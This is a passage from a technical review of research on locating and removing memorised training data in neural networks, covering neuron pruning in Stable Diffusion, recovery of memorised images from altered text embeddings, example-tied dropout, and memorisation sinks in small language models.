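These artificial locations need not resemble natural storage. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight, so a memorised address might be stored in a few neurons, in a direction that spans many weights, or both. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks of whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised about as much as they did with masks of scattered weights. They kept the scattered masks because those make no assumptions about a model's architecture. They acknowledge that ordinary networks may not store memories in any one place.

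### Memorised images that return

Researchers have also tested pruning on image generators, some of which reproduce a training image almost exactly when given its original caption. Two methods are meant to prevent this by removing the weights that cause it.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, search the layers through which Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator, receives its text prompt. Their method, NeMo, compares each neuron's activity on a memorised caption with its usual activity:

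$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is the neuron's activity on the caption, and *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation on captions that the model has not memorised. NeMo starts with neurons at least five standard deviations from their mean and lowers this threshold until switching off the selected neurons stops the replication. It then switches them back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and drops those that make no difference to the replication. Often only a few neurons remain, sometimes just one.

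Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, use Wanda's score but delete high-scoring weights rather than low-scoring ones. They delete a weight if its score is in the top 1% for memorised captions and is also higher on those captions than on an empty prompt. They found much the same weights with different groups of memorised captions, and take this as evidence that memorised images share a small region of the network. But some of these weights may respond strongly to any detailed caption, and comparing with an empty prompt does not rule this out.

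Both methods greatly reduce replication from the original captions. However, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding Dori* that altering the text embeddings, the numerical form in which the generator receives a prompt, can make it reproduce the images again. Similar alterations did not reproduce images that the model had not memorised, so information about the memorised images must have remained in its weights. Heavier pruning by Wanda's score prevented recovery but badly damaged the generator.

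These results fit a caveat in the earlier NeMo paper, which several of the same researchers wrote. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that the neurons they found trigger the replication and that other parts of the network carry it out. Removing those neurons would then block one route to the image without deleting it.

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further, arguing that memorisation in these models is not local. They gave each method different embeddings that all produced the same image, and measured how much the weights it selected overlapped. With the Wanda score, the shared weights made up less than 60% of the combined selection in most layers. For both methods, the overlap was about the same as for captions of different images.

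This is good evidence that the methods' choices depend on the prompt as well as the image, but weaker evidence about storage. Both methods select weights by their activity, and different prompts can retrieve the same stored information through different activations. The two methods also chose different layers from each other, but they search different kinds of layer. Fine-tuning the whole generator on many altered embeddings resisted recovery much better than pruning did and preserved image quality. So a broader change can work where these masks failed, though this doesn't rule out a narrower change that would also work.

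### Choosing the location before training

Because memorised data can be hard to find after training, researchers can instead try to decide where it will go before training starts. Maini and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called example-tied dropout, after their gradient measurements showed no layer that specialised in memorising. The method keeps some neurons in each layer always active. It gives each training example a few neurons of its own from the remainder, and switches these on only when the network trains on that example. After training, it permanently switches off all the example-specific neurons.

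They tested this on three image collections in which 10% of the labels were wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after the switch-off.

| Images | Wrong labels reproduced | Correctly labelled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| House numbers | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

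The 3.1% for CIFAR-10 is close to what a network trained without the wrong labels would get. With an accuracy of 82.7%, such a network misclassifies 17.3% of images. If these errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, its predictions match a randomly chosen wrong label about 1.9% of the time. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network lost were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original collection, the kinds of images that Feldman expects a network to memorise.

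Networks trained with ordinary dropout or with most of their weights removed still reproduced at least 99.5% of the wrong labels, so having fewer active neurons does not alone explain the result. The method worked across a range of settings, though slightly more of the wrong labels remained when a larger share of neurons was permanently active.

Memorised text is harder to locate because it also consists of ordinary language. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In another version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Integrated gradients could find neurons whose removal erased the random strings with little harm to the model. Removing the repeated stories was much harder. Tests that plant random strings may therefore make localisation look easier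 than it is for natural text.

Ghosal and colleagues first tried to separate the two by masking gradients, much as LACUNA does. Training on repeated stories changed only the memorisation neurons, and training on all other text changed only the general ones. The model learned more slowly than usual, and deleting the memorisation neurons harmed its predictions on new stories, more so as training went on.

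Masking a neuron's gradient stops it from learning, but the neuron still affects the output. Suppose the correct output is 10 and a memorisation neuron always adds 3. The general neurons learn to supply the other 7, so deleting the memorisation neuron leaves the output 3 too low. A model can therefore depend on weights that ordinary text never changed, which complicates erasing data by deleting the weights reserved for it.

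Memorisation sinks adapt example-tied dropout to language models. In the small models, 70% of the MLP neurons are always active and learn from all the text. The other 30% form a pool of sinks, and each document always activates the same 30% of that pool, chosen by its identification number. Documents can share sinks, so the model doesn't need a separate set of neurons for each one. Because each sink is off most of the time, the rest of the model can't come to depend on it.

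The always-active neurons also train on the repeated story, so they could still memorise it. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the text seen between repetitions keeps overwriting memories in these neurons, while memories in the sinks are protected because the sinks are active less often. General patterns survive in the always-active neurons because many documents reinforce them.

With the sinks removed, the small model predicted new stories about as well as one trained normally. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models still benefited from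 the repetition and predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story only once.

These results measure loss, so they don't show how often the model recites a passage. Exact recitation is easily disrupted, so closing half the gap might stop most of it, but Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could still extract the stories. The method also requires every copy of a document to carry the same identification number, so near-duplicates on the web would have to be recognised before training. It tolerated errors in up to 10% of the repetitions but worked much less well with errors in half of them. The method can't help a model already trained without sinks.
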